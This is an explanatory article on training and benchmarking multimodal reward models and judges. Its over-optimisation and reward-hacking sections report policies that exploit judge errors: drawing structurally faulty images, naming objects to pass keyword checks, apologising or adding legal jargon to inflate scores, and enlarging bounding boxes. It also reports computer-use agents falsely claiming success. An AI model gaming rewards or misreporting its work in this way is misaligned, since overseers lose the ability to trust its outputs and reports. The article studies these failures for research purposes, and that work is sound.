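# Training Stronger Multimodal Reward Models and Judges

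## What reward models and multimodal judges are

A reward model scores or ranks another model's outputs as a stand-in for human judgement. Developers train AI systems against these scores on tasks where no simple rule separates good answers from bad ones and paying people to read every answer would cost too much. A multimodal judge is a reward model for tasks that involve images or video as well as text. Developers usually build one from a pretrained vision-language model, a neural network that has already learned from large amounts of pictures and text and can write about what an image contains. This starting model is called the backbone, and the model that learns from the judge's scores is called the policy.

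*MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a task for such a judge, which pairs a photograph with the question "What is the attire of the kayaker?" Suppose the kayaker wears yellow. One answer reads "Yellow." Another reads "The kayaker is wearing a bright red paddling jacket, a sensible choice for cold water." The second answer is more detailed and fluent, but it gets the colour wrong. If the judge scores it higher, training pushes the policy towards fluent mistakes about colour. Some judges also handle the reverse task of comparing two pictures generated from a caption.

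### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry loss

The training data comes from people. An annotator looks at the photograph, the question and both answers, and marks the better answer. The prompt, the two responses and the mark form a preference pair. Such comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations of a good answer (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). Annotators can also rank more than two responses. For OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had labelers rank between four and nine responses per prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, which overlap heavily. When the team shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they fed in all the pairs from each prompt together.

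To turn choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect that strength with some noise. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the usual form. The probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B is σ(r_A − r_B), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give 0.5, a coin flip. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which comes to minimising this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

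−log σ(r_better − r_worse)

If the reward model gives "Yellow" a score of 1.2 and the red jacket 0.4, the difference is 0.8, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If the two scores are reversed, the probability falls to 0.31 and the loss rises to 1.17. The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference also grows in size, from 0.31 to 0.69, so the training signal is more than twice as strong when the pair is in the wrong order.

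The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 0.37. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that two reward functions whose difference depends only on the prompt predict the same preferences and, under the standard training objective, lead to the same best policy. The loss therefore trains the model on score differences between answers to one prompt, and not directly on how answers to different prompts compare. A score of 1.2 may belong to an excellent answer on one prompt and to the better of two poor answers on another. Because the loss sets no zero point, Ouyang and colleagues chose one by shifting the scores so that their labelers' demonstrations averaged zero.

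### Three forms of judge

*BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts multimodal judges into three forms, which differ in their inputs and in how much text they must generate.

| Form | Takes in | Puts out | Cost to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | Prompt, image, one response | One number | One pass through the network per response |
| Generative judge | Instructions, prompt, image, usually two responses | A verdict in text, often after written reasoning | Text generation for every comparison; the most expensive form when the reasoning is long |
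| Critic-based judge | Prompt, image, one response | A written critique and one number | Text generation for every critique, plus a scoring step |

A scalar reward model keeps the backbone but replaces the layer that would choose the next word with a reward head, a small network that turns the backbone's internal state into one number. The Bradley–Terry loss trains this form directly. The model is fast but gives no reasons for its scores. If the red jacket answer gets 1.2 and "Yellow" gets 0.4, a developer cannot tell from these scores whether the network misread the photograph or rewarded the longer sentence.

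A generative judge keeps the layer that chooses words, so the simplest version needs only a prompt and no training. In a well-known prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, reprinted by Lambert, the judge is told to give a short explanation, not to let the order or length of the answers affect the result, and to end with a verdict of A, B or a tie. Developers can also train the judge on preference pairs by raising the probability of the verdict that matches the annotator's label. To get a score that can steer training, rather than only a verdict, *GRAM* (2025) compares each response with a reference answer and uses the probability that the response wins.

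Critic-based judges fall between the other two types. The model first writes an assessment of the response ("the jacket in the image is yellow, not red"), and a reward head then scores that assessment. In the survey *Sailing by the Stars*, Wu (2025) calls designs that combine a score with a critique "semi-scalar". People can read and check the critique. However, the score depends on it, and Zhang and colleagues found that a poorly trained critic makes the final score worse.

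Judging responses takes more computation when the input includes images than when it is only text. A picture or video often takes up most of the input, and an ordinary scalar reward model processes it again for every response it scores. *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a scalar model that avoids this repetition by reading all the candidates in one sequence and scoring them together. With four candidates, it ran up to 3.9 times faster than scoring them one at a time. A generative judge that compares two answers at a time would need six comparisons to cover every pair of the same four, and it would have to generate new text for each.

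### How scores steer a policy

The simplest way to use a judge leaves the policy unchanged. In Best-of-N, the policy writes N responses to a prompt, the judge scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. If two of eight answers about the kayaker mention yellow, a good judge will pick one of them, but if none do, Best-of-N can't add the missing detail.

Training goes further by changing what the policy tends to write. The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Ouyang and colleagues describe in three steps. First, labelers write sample answers, and the developers train a starting policy to imitate them. Second, labelers rank the policy's outputs, and the developers train a reward model on those rankings. Third, the policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to score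 higher. The second and third steps can repeat, using new comparisons of the improved policy's outputs.

The last step maximises the average score minus a penalty, which is β times the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. KL divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. The penalty is needed because the reward model learned from a particular range of answers, and its scores may mean little far outside that range. Without the penalty, a policy trained to score well will drift there.

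Most algorithms for this step are policy-gradient methods. They sample responses from the current policy, then raise the probability of those that scored above a baseline and lower it for the rest. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Ouyang and colleagues used, estimates the baseline with a separate value model, typically about as large as the policy.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the value model. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses and computes each response's training signal, or advantage, by subtracting the group's mean score from the response's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Four responses with scores of 1.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.0 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.44, so their advantages are about 1.6, −0.2, −0.2 and −1.1. The subtraction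 removes any constant that the judge adds to every answer on a prompt, which suits a reward model trained only on comparisons. If all four scores were equal, every advantage would be zero, so the reward variance, or the spread of a judge's scores over the policy's likely responses, matters as well as the order of the scores.

Rafailov and colleagues showed that a policy can serve as its own reward model, so Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) doesn't train a separate one. They replaced each score in the Bradley–Terry loss with β times the logarithm of the probability the policy gives the response divided by the probability a frozen reference model gives it. Training on preference pairs with this loss raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, without sampling new responses or scoring them with a reward model. The pairs still need labels, which many developers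 now get from a generative judge.

### Base competence and taste

The usual measure of a judge is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which it picks the response labeled as better. Random guessing scores 50%. The highest achievable accuracy is harder to determine because people disagree about which response is better. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues split them into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models were 72.4% accurate on labelers in the training groups and 69.6% accurate on the group left out. On labels like these, a judge that scores in the low seventies may be about as accurate as another labeler.

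Some of that disagreement is a matter of taste. One annotator may prefer the bare answer "Yellow" and another a full sentence, and neither is mistaken. Ouyang and colleagues said that their method aligned the model with "a specific group of people", mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than with human values in general. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) argues that a contested pair can have several defensible verdicts, and that a judge limited to one score per response has to commit to one of them.

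Recognising the colour of the jacket takes base competence, meaning the abilities a judge needs for every comparison, regardless of whose preferences it applies: perceiving the image, knowing facts, reasoning, and weighing two answers on their merits. Much of this competence comes from the backbone. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) gives this as the reason developers usually make reward models by fine-tuning a large language model, which already has the understanding of meaning that scoring requires. Taste can instead be specified in the prompt, as in *Omni-Reward* (2025), which lets the user state a preference in words as part of the input. If a user asks for one-word answers, the judge no longer has to decide which style is better, but it still has to see that the jacket is yellow.

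Comparing two answers is a separate ability from perceiving the image. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Park, Choi et al., 2026) tested this by taking correct answers and altering only visual details, such as a colour, a count or a position, while leaving the reasoning intact. Judges ranked each original against its altered copy and separately answered a direct question about the visual detail. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model, ranked 30.5% of the pairs wrongly. In 14.0% of all pairs, it also failed the direct question, so it had probably misread the image. In 16.4%, it answered the direct question correctly but still failed to rank the accurate answer first. Flex-Judge-VL-7B, a model trained for judging, made fewer errors of both kinds (9.4% and 14.1%), but the second kind remained more common. The direct question is only a proxy for what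 a model perceives while judging, but better perception alone would probably not have fixed most of these errors.

High pairwise accuracy does not guarantee base competence either. A judge can match the labels through a shortcut, a cue such as length or wording that predicts the label in the training data without measuring quality. For example, a judge that always chose the shorter answer would get the kayaker example right. When reward models do well on fixed test sets but then fail in RLHF, *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) attributes the failure to such shortcuts, which taught the models to give the right label for the wrong reasons.

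### From text to images

Lambert traces modern RLHF to a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. In that work, people compared examples of agents' behaviour in Atari games, and a reward predictor learned from their choices. Researchers began applying the method to language models in 2019, and OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same approach it had used for InstructGPT. Fact-RLHF, an early multimodal version from 2023, used a scalar reward meant to reduce false statements about images.

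In 2024 researchers turned to general vision-language models that were simply prompted to judge. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen et al., 2024) tested eleven of them. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4V, matched the human choice on 77.3% of pairs when ties were left out and 63.6% when they were included. It did much worse at grading single answers from 1 to 5, where its scores correlated with human scores at only 0.49. Google's Gemini gave nearly every answer about a 4. Six of the paper's authors supplied the human judgements, so these figures measure agreement with a small and rather expert group.

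Dedicated multimodal reward models became common in 2025. IXC-2.5-Reward and Skywork-VL-Reward added a reward head to a vision-language backbone, MM-RLHF-Reward combined a critique with a score, and R1-Reward generated its reasoning before the verdict. Wang and colleagues describe a shift since then towards generative judges, and name the shortage of labelled multimodal preference data as the main obstacle to training them at scale. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (October 2026) uses no human preference labels in training. Its reward head learns to score an image's web caption above a deliberately altered copy.

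## How a weak reward model limits the model it trains

During reinforcement learning, a judge's scores are the only information the policy gets about which of its answers are good. If the judge can't tell a yellow jacket from a red one, its scores won't reflect that difference, and training won't teach the policy to get the colour right. If the judge also has a mistaken preference, say for long answers, training pushes the policy towards the answers whose scores that preference inflates most, rather than averaging the mistake out. A judge's weaknesses should therefore either limit what the policy can gain or make the policy worse. Experiments support each step of this argument, with some exceptions, and also show that a judge's pairwise accuracy poorly predicts how much a policy will gain.

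### Differences the scores miss

Under GRPO, a policy learns nothing from a group of answers with equal scores. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when scores miss one quality, in this case structural soundness. They trained Janus-Pro, a model that draws pictures from captions, on several rewards, including HPS, which predicts human preferences between pictures; an object detector, which checks that the requested objects are there; and a fine-tuned vision-language model, which judges how well picture and caption match. Under every reward, the policy drew pictures with structural faults, such as duplicated limbs, bent tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head.

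To find out why, the team collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean and one faulty picture for the same caption. HPS scored the clean picture higher in 108 pairs and lower in 94, which is close to chance. The detector gave tied scores in 143 pairs and the caption-matching model in 149. The team then built an extra reward for spotting faults by tuning the prompt of a general vision-language model, and it ranked 161 of the pairs correctly. Training with HPS alone had raised the policy's realism score on the WISE benchmark from 0.36 to 0.45, but HPS's failure to detect faults limited the gain. Adding the new reward to HPS raised the score to 0.58.

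Training can also improve a quality that the scores don't measure if it tends to accompany one that they do measure, though the improvement may be small. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about charts and rewarded only the format of its answers. The reward grew 4.7-fold and accuracy grew 1.1-fold.

### Over-optimisation

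Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Over-optimisation is the stage of training when the judge's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns high scores by exploiting the judge's errors.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect systematically. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either PPO or Best-of-N, and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

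The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score went on climbing. The team described the gain in gold score with two formulas, in which d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and its starting point:

Best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast that improvement declines. The Best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and returns to zero when d is 5. Halving β doubles both the peak gain and the distance at which it occurs. In the experiments, β fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, so larger proxies allowed more optimisation before quality fell. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons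 did little better than chance.

Even a weak reward model, with only 12 million parameters, improved policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters until the gold score peaked. The larger policy gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping training early and did not raise the gold score that the policy reached at a given KL divergence.

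Gao and colleagues distinguish two reasons why the proxy and gold scores diverge. The first is noise. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, then half of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in true quality. Such noise slows improvement but never reverses it, so it can't explain why the gold score falls. The gold score probably falls because the policy starts producing answers outside the range that the reward model was trained on. For instance, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data but stop being better at ten times the length. The experiment leaves out errors by human annotators, because it treats the gold model's scores as correct by definition.

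DPO is also prone to overoptimization, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula used for reinforcement learning also fits DPO-style methods well, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

Gao and colleagues found no tidy rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. In their model, the gain in true quality can't exceed

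σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true quality among responses, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all responses that could answer a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K passes the data term, further optimisation can't add anything and risks doing harm. The bound holds however the developer fits the reward model.

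In experiments on the role of data, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best gold score each proxy could produce grew in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Plain log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, but both curves are very flat. √log M rises from 2.5 at 600 comparisons to 3.6 at 300,000. The theory assumes that every response's quality is independent of every other's, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside the dataset. A good backbone breaks this assumption because it can apply what it learned about one jacket to another, and that may be one way past the limit.

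### Reward hacking with images

Yao and colleagues ran the closest multimodal counterpart to these experiments. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on image questions that the models should answer if safe and refuse if risky. A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, was the reference judge of true quality. The training rewards were scoring rules of increasing detail. The outcome-only rule scored the output's structure and strongly favoured refusal. The answer-aware rule also matched keywords against a reference answer. The evidence-aware rule added a keyword check on the visual details the model cited. The table gives the percentage of answers the reference judge classed as reward hacking.

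| Training reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Answer-aware | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| Evidence-aware (keywords) | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

Under the outcome-only rule, the 2B model's reward rose while its quality fell by almost a full point on a ten-point scale. Larger models hacked less, yet 54.9% of the 32B model's answers were worse than those it gave before reinforcement learning. The answer-aware rule raised average quality at every size, although about a quarter of the 32B model's answers got worse. In several settings, hacking was more common among the answers whose reward rose than among all answers, so training was producing new failures as well as leaving old ones in place.

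The evidence-aware row is the most relevant to judges. Hacking rose at every size even though the reward checked for visual evidence. A policy could pass the keyword check by naming objects without describing them correctly. On chart questions, the team used a vision-language model to check the evidence instead, and the hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. The task also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the checker's reliability, but it fits the idea that a judge with poor perception can be worse than one that ignores the image. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar trick in which a model asked to draw a box around an object enlarges the box to score better on overlap.

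Text-only training shows more clearly how a policy can amplify a single error in the reward model. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to favour responses that contained apologies, and the policy apologised more and more until training collapsed. *Better Call Reward* (2026) followed a GRPO run on legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. The KL divergence from the starting policy was still below 0.01, so a small divergence does not guarantee that accuracy will hold. By the end of training, the answers had more citations and legal jargon, and accuracy on a larger set had dropped by 43 percentage points.

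A judge's benchmark accuracy may not predict how well it trains a policy. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracies differed by less than one percentage point on each of three text benchmarks. It used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. The study then compared the judges' written reasons with reference reasons. On one benchmark, the reasons didn't match for 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40% of Qwen3-14B's. For example, a judge might praise a response's bullet points when its real merit was empathy. Two judges are too few to prove that bad reasons caused the collapse, but one would expect a collapse if the policy had learned to produce whatever the judge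 was actually rewarding.

### Reward variance

A judge can also hold a policy back without making a single ranking error. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain this through reward variance. For one prompt, it is the average squared distance between a response's score and the policy's mean score, with each response weighted by the probability that the policy writes it:

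Var = Σ π(y) · (r(y) − r̄)²

Here π(y) is the probability of response y, r(y) is its score, and r̄ is the policy's mean score. Pairwise accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reward variance depends on how far apart they are, mainly among responses that the policy is likely to generate.

Suppose a policy can give three answers to the kayaker question. Answer A gets the colour wrong, answer B is just "Yellow", and answer C describes the whole outfit correctly. C is the best answer and A is the worst, but the policy hardly ever writes C.

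| | A | B | C | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the policy | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | | |
| Accurate judge's scores | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 3 of 3 | 0.0098 |
| Inaccurate judge's scores | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 0.2475 |

The accurate judge ranks every pair correctly but barely separates A from B, the two answers the policy usually gives. The inaccurate judge wrongly ranks B above C but separates A from B sharply.

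In the simplest case, each answer has its own adjustable weight, and the first push on that weight equals the answer's probability times its score minus the mean score. Under the accurate judge, the mean is 0.0149, so the push on C is 0.01 × 0.985, or about 0.0099. Under the inaccurate judge, the mean is 0.495, so the push on B is 0.49 × 0.505, or about 0.247. The inaccurate judge therefore pushes the policy from the wrong colour to the right one 25 times as hard, but it will also leave the policy at B because it scores B above C.

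Razin and colleagues prove that this slowness is general. For any language model that chooses words in the standard way, the time that training needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

where the average runs over the training prompts and the variance is that of the starting policy. The bound applies to true quality as well as to the judge's own score, and accuracy appears nowhere in it. In the example, a 25-fold difference in variance makes the minimum time about three times as long. The proof builds on an earlier result that low variance makes the gradient, the direction and size of each training step, very small. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives shrink along with it, so the gradient can't recover quickly as training proceeds.

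Two more theorems cover the simplified case with one weight per answer. According to the first, for any starting policy there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow, and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes it fast. The fast one gives a single good answer a much higher score than every other answer and may rank the rest in any order. Reward models that work well for training and ones that work badly exist at almost every level of accuracy, so the theorem doesn't mean that accurate reward models are bad for training.

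The other theorem is that the best reward model depends on the policy. In the three-answer example, suppose a second policy writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.50, 0.01 and 0.49. With the same scores, the variance is now 0.2498 for the accurate judge and 0.0675 for the inaccurate one. The accurate judge, which was nearly useless for training the first policy, is therefore the better choice for training the second. A leaderboard that gives a single ranking of judges for all policies can't reflect this.

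Multiplying all the scores by a constant would raise the variance, but it isn't an easy fix. When the variance is low, sampling noise can swamp the gradient, and scaling enlarges the noise along with the signal. In preliminary tests by Razin and colleagues, scaling didn't change the pattern. GRPO rescales automatically when it divides by the group's standard deviation. If the scores were exact, this would let the 0.01 gap between A and B fully affect training. But a real judge's scores probably contain errors larger than 0.01, which GRPO would also enlarge.

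### Testing variance against accuracy

To test the theory on real language models, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of on-policy preference pairs, in which the Pythia policy wrote both responses, and off-policy pairs, in which other models wrote them. For a sixth reward model, they kept the true reward's ranking but moved its scores closer together, which made the model perfectly accurate but low in variance. They put all the scores on a common scale before comparing them.

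| Reward used for training | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy data | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy data | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy data | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy data | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy data | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
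| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model whose scores were squeezed close together raised true quality significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, or passes through the prompts, training on one of the imperfect reward models even worked better than training on the true reward. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with a simple average of variance and accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy alone was negative, at −0.28 on-policy and −0.51 off-policy. The negative figures call for some caution because the comparison includes a model that the team built to be accurate and slow. All of the correlations are rough because they come from only a handful of reward models.

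The two accuracy columns rank the reward models in nearly opposite order. The reward model trained on no on-policy data was the best of the five on other models' responses and the worst on the policy's own. Reward models with this pattern were poor at training policies and tended to cause reward hacking. Standard benchmarks report off-policy accuracy because their responses come from a fixed collection of models, but during training the reward model scores only the current policy's responses. On-policy data also becomes outdated as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues' formula suggests that, if its coefficients stay constant, collecting fresh labels and retraining the reward model k times over the same total distance adds βd log k to the final gold score. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) pursues a related idea, using on-policy feedback to improve the reward model while the policy trains.

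### The case for accuracy

High variance doesn't help if the reward model gives higher scores to worse responses. Razin and colleagues also tried four public reward models on several policies, and the best one depended on the policy. One of them, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and true quality didn't rise to match.

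The reward model's accuracy matters more the longer training runs. In the Pythia experiment, true quality levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models than under the true reward, and it could fall. Policies trained with accurate reward models also tended to reach a given quality with less KL divergence from the starting policy. High reward variance helps mainly in short runs, which are common because developers want to stop before reward hacking sets in.

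For Best-of-N, the spread of the scores doesn't matter, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. With 100 samples from the first policy in the example, C appears at least once 63% of the time, and the accurate judge picks it whenever it appears. The inaccurate judge almost always picks B instead.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that over-optimisation comes mainly from ranking errors among the highest-scoring responses, because training makes those responses more likely. A reward model that ranks the best answers correctly can guide training well even if it confuses the bad ones. Base competence therefore matters more as the policy improves, since telling a good description of the kayaker from a slightly better one takes finer perception than rejecting one that mentions a red jacket.

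Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, work out which reward errors harm training and which don't. An answer that scores below the policy's mean generally doesn't gain probability, so an error in its exact score usually makes no difference. Errors on answers that the policy almost never writes are also mostly harmless. Some errors help. In one simulation, the best answer was worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1, and the policy was initially more likely to give the mediocre answer than the best one. Training on these true values moved the policy to the mediocre answer, where it stalled. When the team scored the mediocre answer at −1 instead of 0.8, the policy went straight to the best one. By the same logic, a judge that undervalued the bare answer "Yellow" might get a policy to the full description sooner.

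A revised accuracy measure does not count a ranking error if the judge scores the worse answers below the policy's mean. Researchers tested it by training four language models with 13 reward models each. The revised measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

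## Which abilities judges need and how benchmarks test them

A judge needs several abilities to pick the better of two answers. Pairwise accuracy combines them into one number, so two judges with the same score may fail on quite different pairs. Benchmarks for multimodal judges also differ in how their builders chose the pairs, labelled them and averaged the results, and these choices can change which judge scores highest.

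### What a judge has to do well

The most basic ability is seeing details. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) asks models how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The correct answer is four, so a judge that counts three will prefer the wrong answer.

A judge can perceive an image correctly and still misjudge an answer because it lacks knowledge or reasons poorly. Suppose one answer credits the painting *Impression, Sunrise* to Monet and another credits it to Manet. A judge that doesn't know who painted it can't tell which answer is right. Or suppose a chart shows sales rising from 40 to 50, and an answer calls this a 20% increase because it divides the difference by 50 instead of 40. A judge may read both numbers correctly and still miss the error.

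Safety judgement includes recognising when an answer should decline to draw a conclusion. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) includes images of people with the question "Is this person rich or poor?" The right answer is "unclear", since nobody can tell from appearance alone. A judge fails if it prefers "rich" because the person is wearing a suit.

Long answers require a judge to find the one difference that matters among hundreds of words or dozens of steps. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave judges records of AI agents carrying out tasks on computers and phones. Two-thirds of the judges' errors were accepting incomplete tasks as complete. In many of the hardest cases, the agent falsely claimed success in its closing message.

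A judge also has to ignore features unrelated to quality, such as length. In *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) paired correct and incorrect solutions of very different lengths. GPT-4.1 chose the correct solution 79% of the time when it was longer, but only 34% of the time when it was shorter. Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, did better when the correct solution was shorter, choosing it 77% of the time, compared with 40% when it was longer.

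Style can mislead a judge in the same way. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning that included pictures with reasoning in text alone. GPT-5 was right on 88.2% of pairs when the better answer had the pictures and on 38.9% when the worse one did. Answer order also matters. When *PLAYLISTEVAL* (Islam and Song, 2026) swapped the two answers in each pair, weaker judges such as Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite changed their verdict on roughly half of the pairs.

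### How benchmarks choose and label their pairs

For *VL-RewardBench*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) wanted answer pairs that would stay difficult as models improved. They started from existing preference datasets covering general requests and hallucinations (statements about things that aren't in the picture). Four small vision-language models judged each pair three times, with the answers in random order. The team kept the 3,785 pairs that every model got wrong in at least two of its three tries. Human annotators then removed mislabelled and ambiguous pairs, which left 932.

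For the reasoning pairs, commercial models answered questions from two existing tests, MMMU-Pro and MathVerse, and the team paired responses whose lengths differed by no more than 10%. GPT-4o drafted the preference labels and people checked them. This added 318 pairs for a total of 1,250, although later papers list 1,247. Each judge sees every pair five times in random order, and its majority verdict is used as its answer.

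The filter makes scores on VL-RewardBench low by design. Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four filtering models, averaged only 33.9% across the three categories, well below the 50% expected from guessing. When Li and colleagues drew pairs at random from the same mix of tasks, Google's Gemini models scored above 95%. A score on this benchmark is therefore a poor measure of how often a judge errs in ordinary use.

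Yasunaga and colleagues built a broader benchmark, Multimodal RewardBench, which has 5,211 pairs of responses in six areas: general correctness, general preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety, and short questions about images. For the knowledge and mathematics questions, one model answered each question ten times, and the team paired a right answer with a wrong one. Because both came from the same model, a judge could tell little from their style about which was right. Experts, who were paid $250 an hour, then checked the working and rejected about 40% of these pairs because the response with the right answer had reached it through faulty steps.

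For general requests, three annotators marked each answer as correct or incorrect and chose the better one in each pair. The team dropped pairs without a clear majority. Coding, safety and short image questions needed no new annotation because answer keys already existed. A judge's final score is the share of pairs it gets right.

*MM-RLHF* (2025) introduced a much smaller test, MM-RLHF-RewardBench, with ten examples from each category of a dataset of responses ranked by people. Each example has several responses, which gives 170 pairs in total. The test measures pairwise accuracy (Acc) and Acc+, which counts an example as correct only if the judge orders all of its pairs correctly. On an example with three ranked responses, a judge that gets two of the three pairs right scores 67% on Acc and 0% on Acc+. The best design in one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments scored 92.9% on Acc and 80.4%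 on Acc+.

Small differences on this benchmark mean little. Most of the Acc+ scores that Zhang and colleagues report differ by multiples of about 2.2 points, which suggests that the benchmark has only about 46 examples. At a score of 80%, the margin of sampling error would be more than ten points either way.

Multimodal RewardBench 2 extends the testing to answers that contain images. It has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: generating a picture from text, editing a picture, producing text mixed with pictures, and reasoning about images. For the first three tasks, nine models judged each candidate pair in both orders, and Hu and colleagues discarded pairs on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. This filter is less strict than VL-RewardBench's because it removes easy pairs without requiring any particular model to fail. Three professional annotators then rated each remaining pair,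 and the team kept only the pairs on which the annotators clearly agreed, which were roughly half.

For the reasoning task, annotators checked each response separately. The losing response either gives a wrong answer or makes major errors on the way to the right one. Each judge evaluates every pair in both orders, and each verdict counts separately, so a judge that always picks the first answer scores 50%.

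### A benchmark organised by ability

Chen and colleagues' M-JudgeBench sorts its 3,712 pairs by what the judge has to do. In 1,364 pairs, the two solutions have similar lengths and one reaches the wrong answer. Another 1,610 pairs test for length bias. In the last 738, both solutions reach the right answer, but the team planted an error in one: a misread image, a logical fallacy, or a small slip such as a miscopied symbol. Labels for the first two groups come from comparing final answers with an answer key.

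Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judge tested, caught 92% to 99% of the planted errors, depending on the type of error. On pairs of solutions of similar length, it scored 87% when two different models had written short solutions and 70% to 74% in the other settings. It did worst on pairs with a bare correct answer and a detailed but wrong solution, getting 23.3% right, compared with 4.4% for GPT-4.1.

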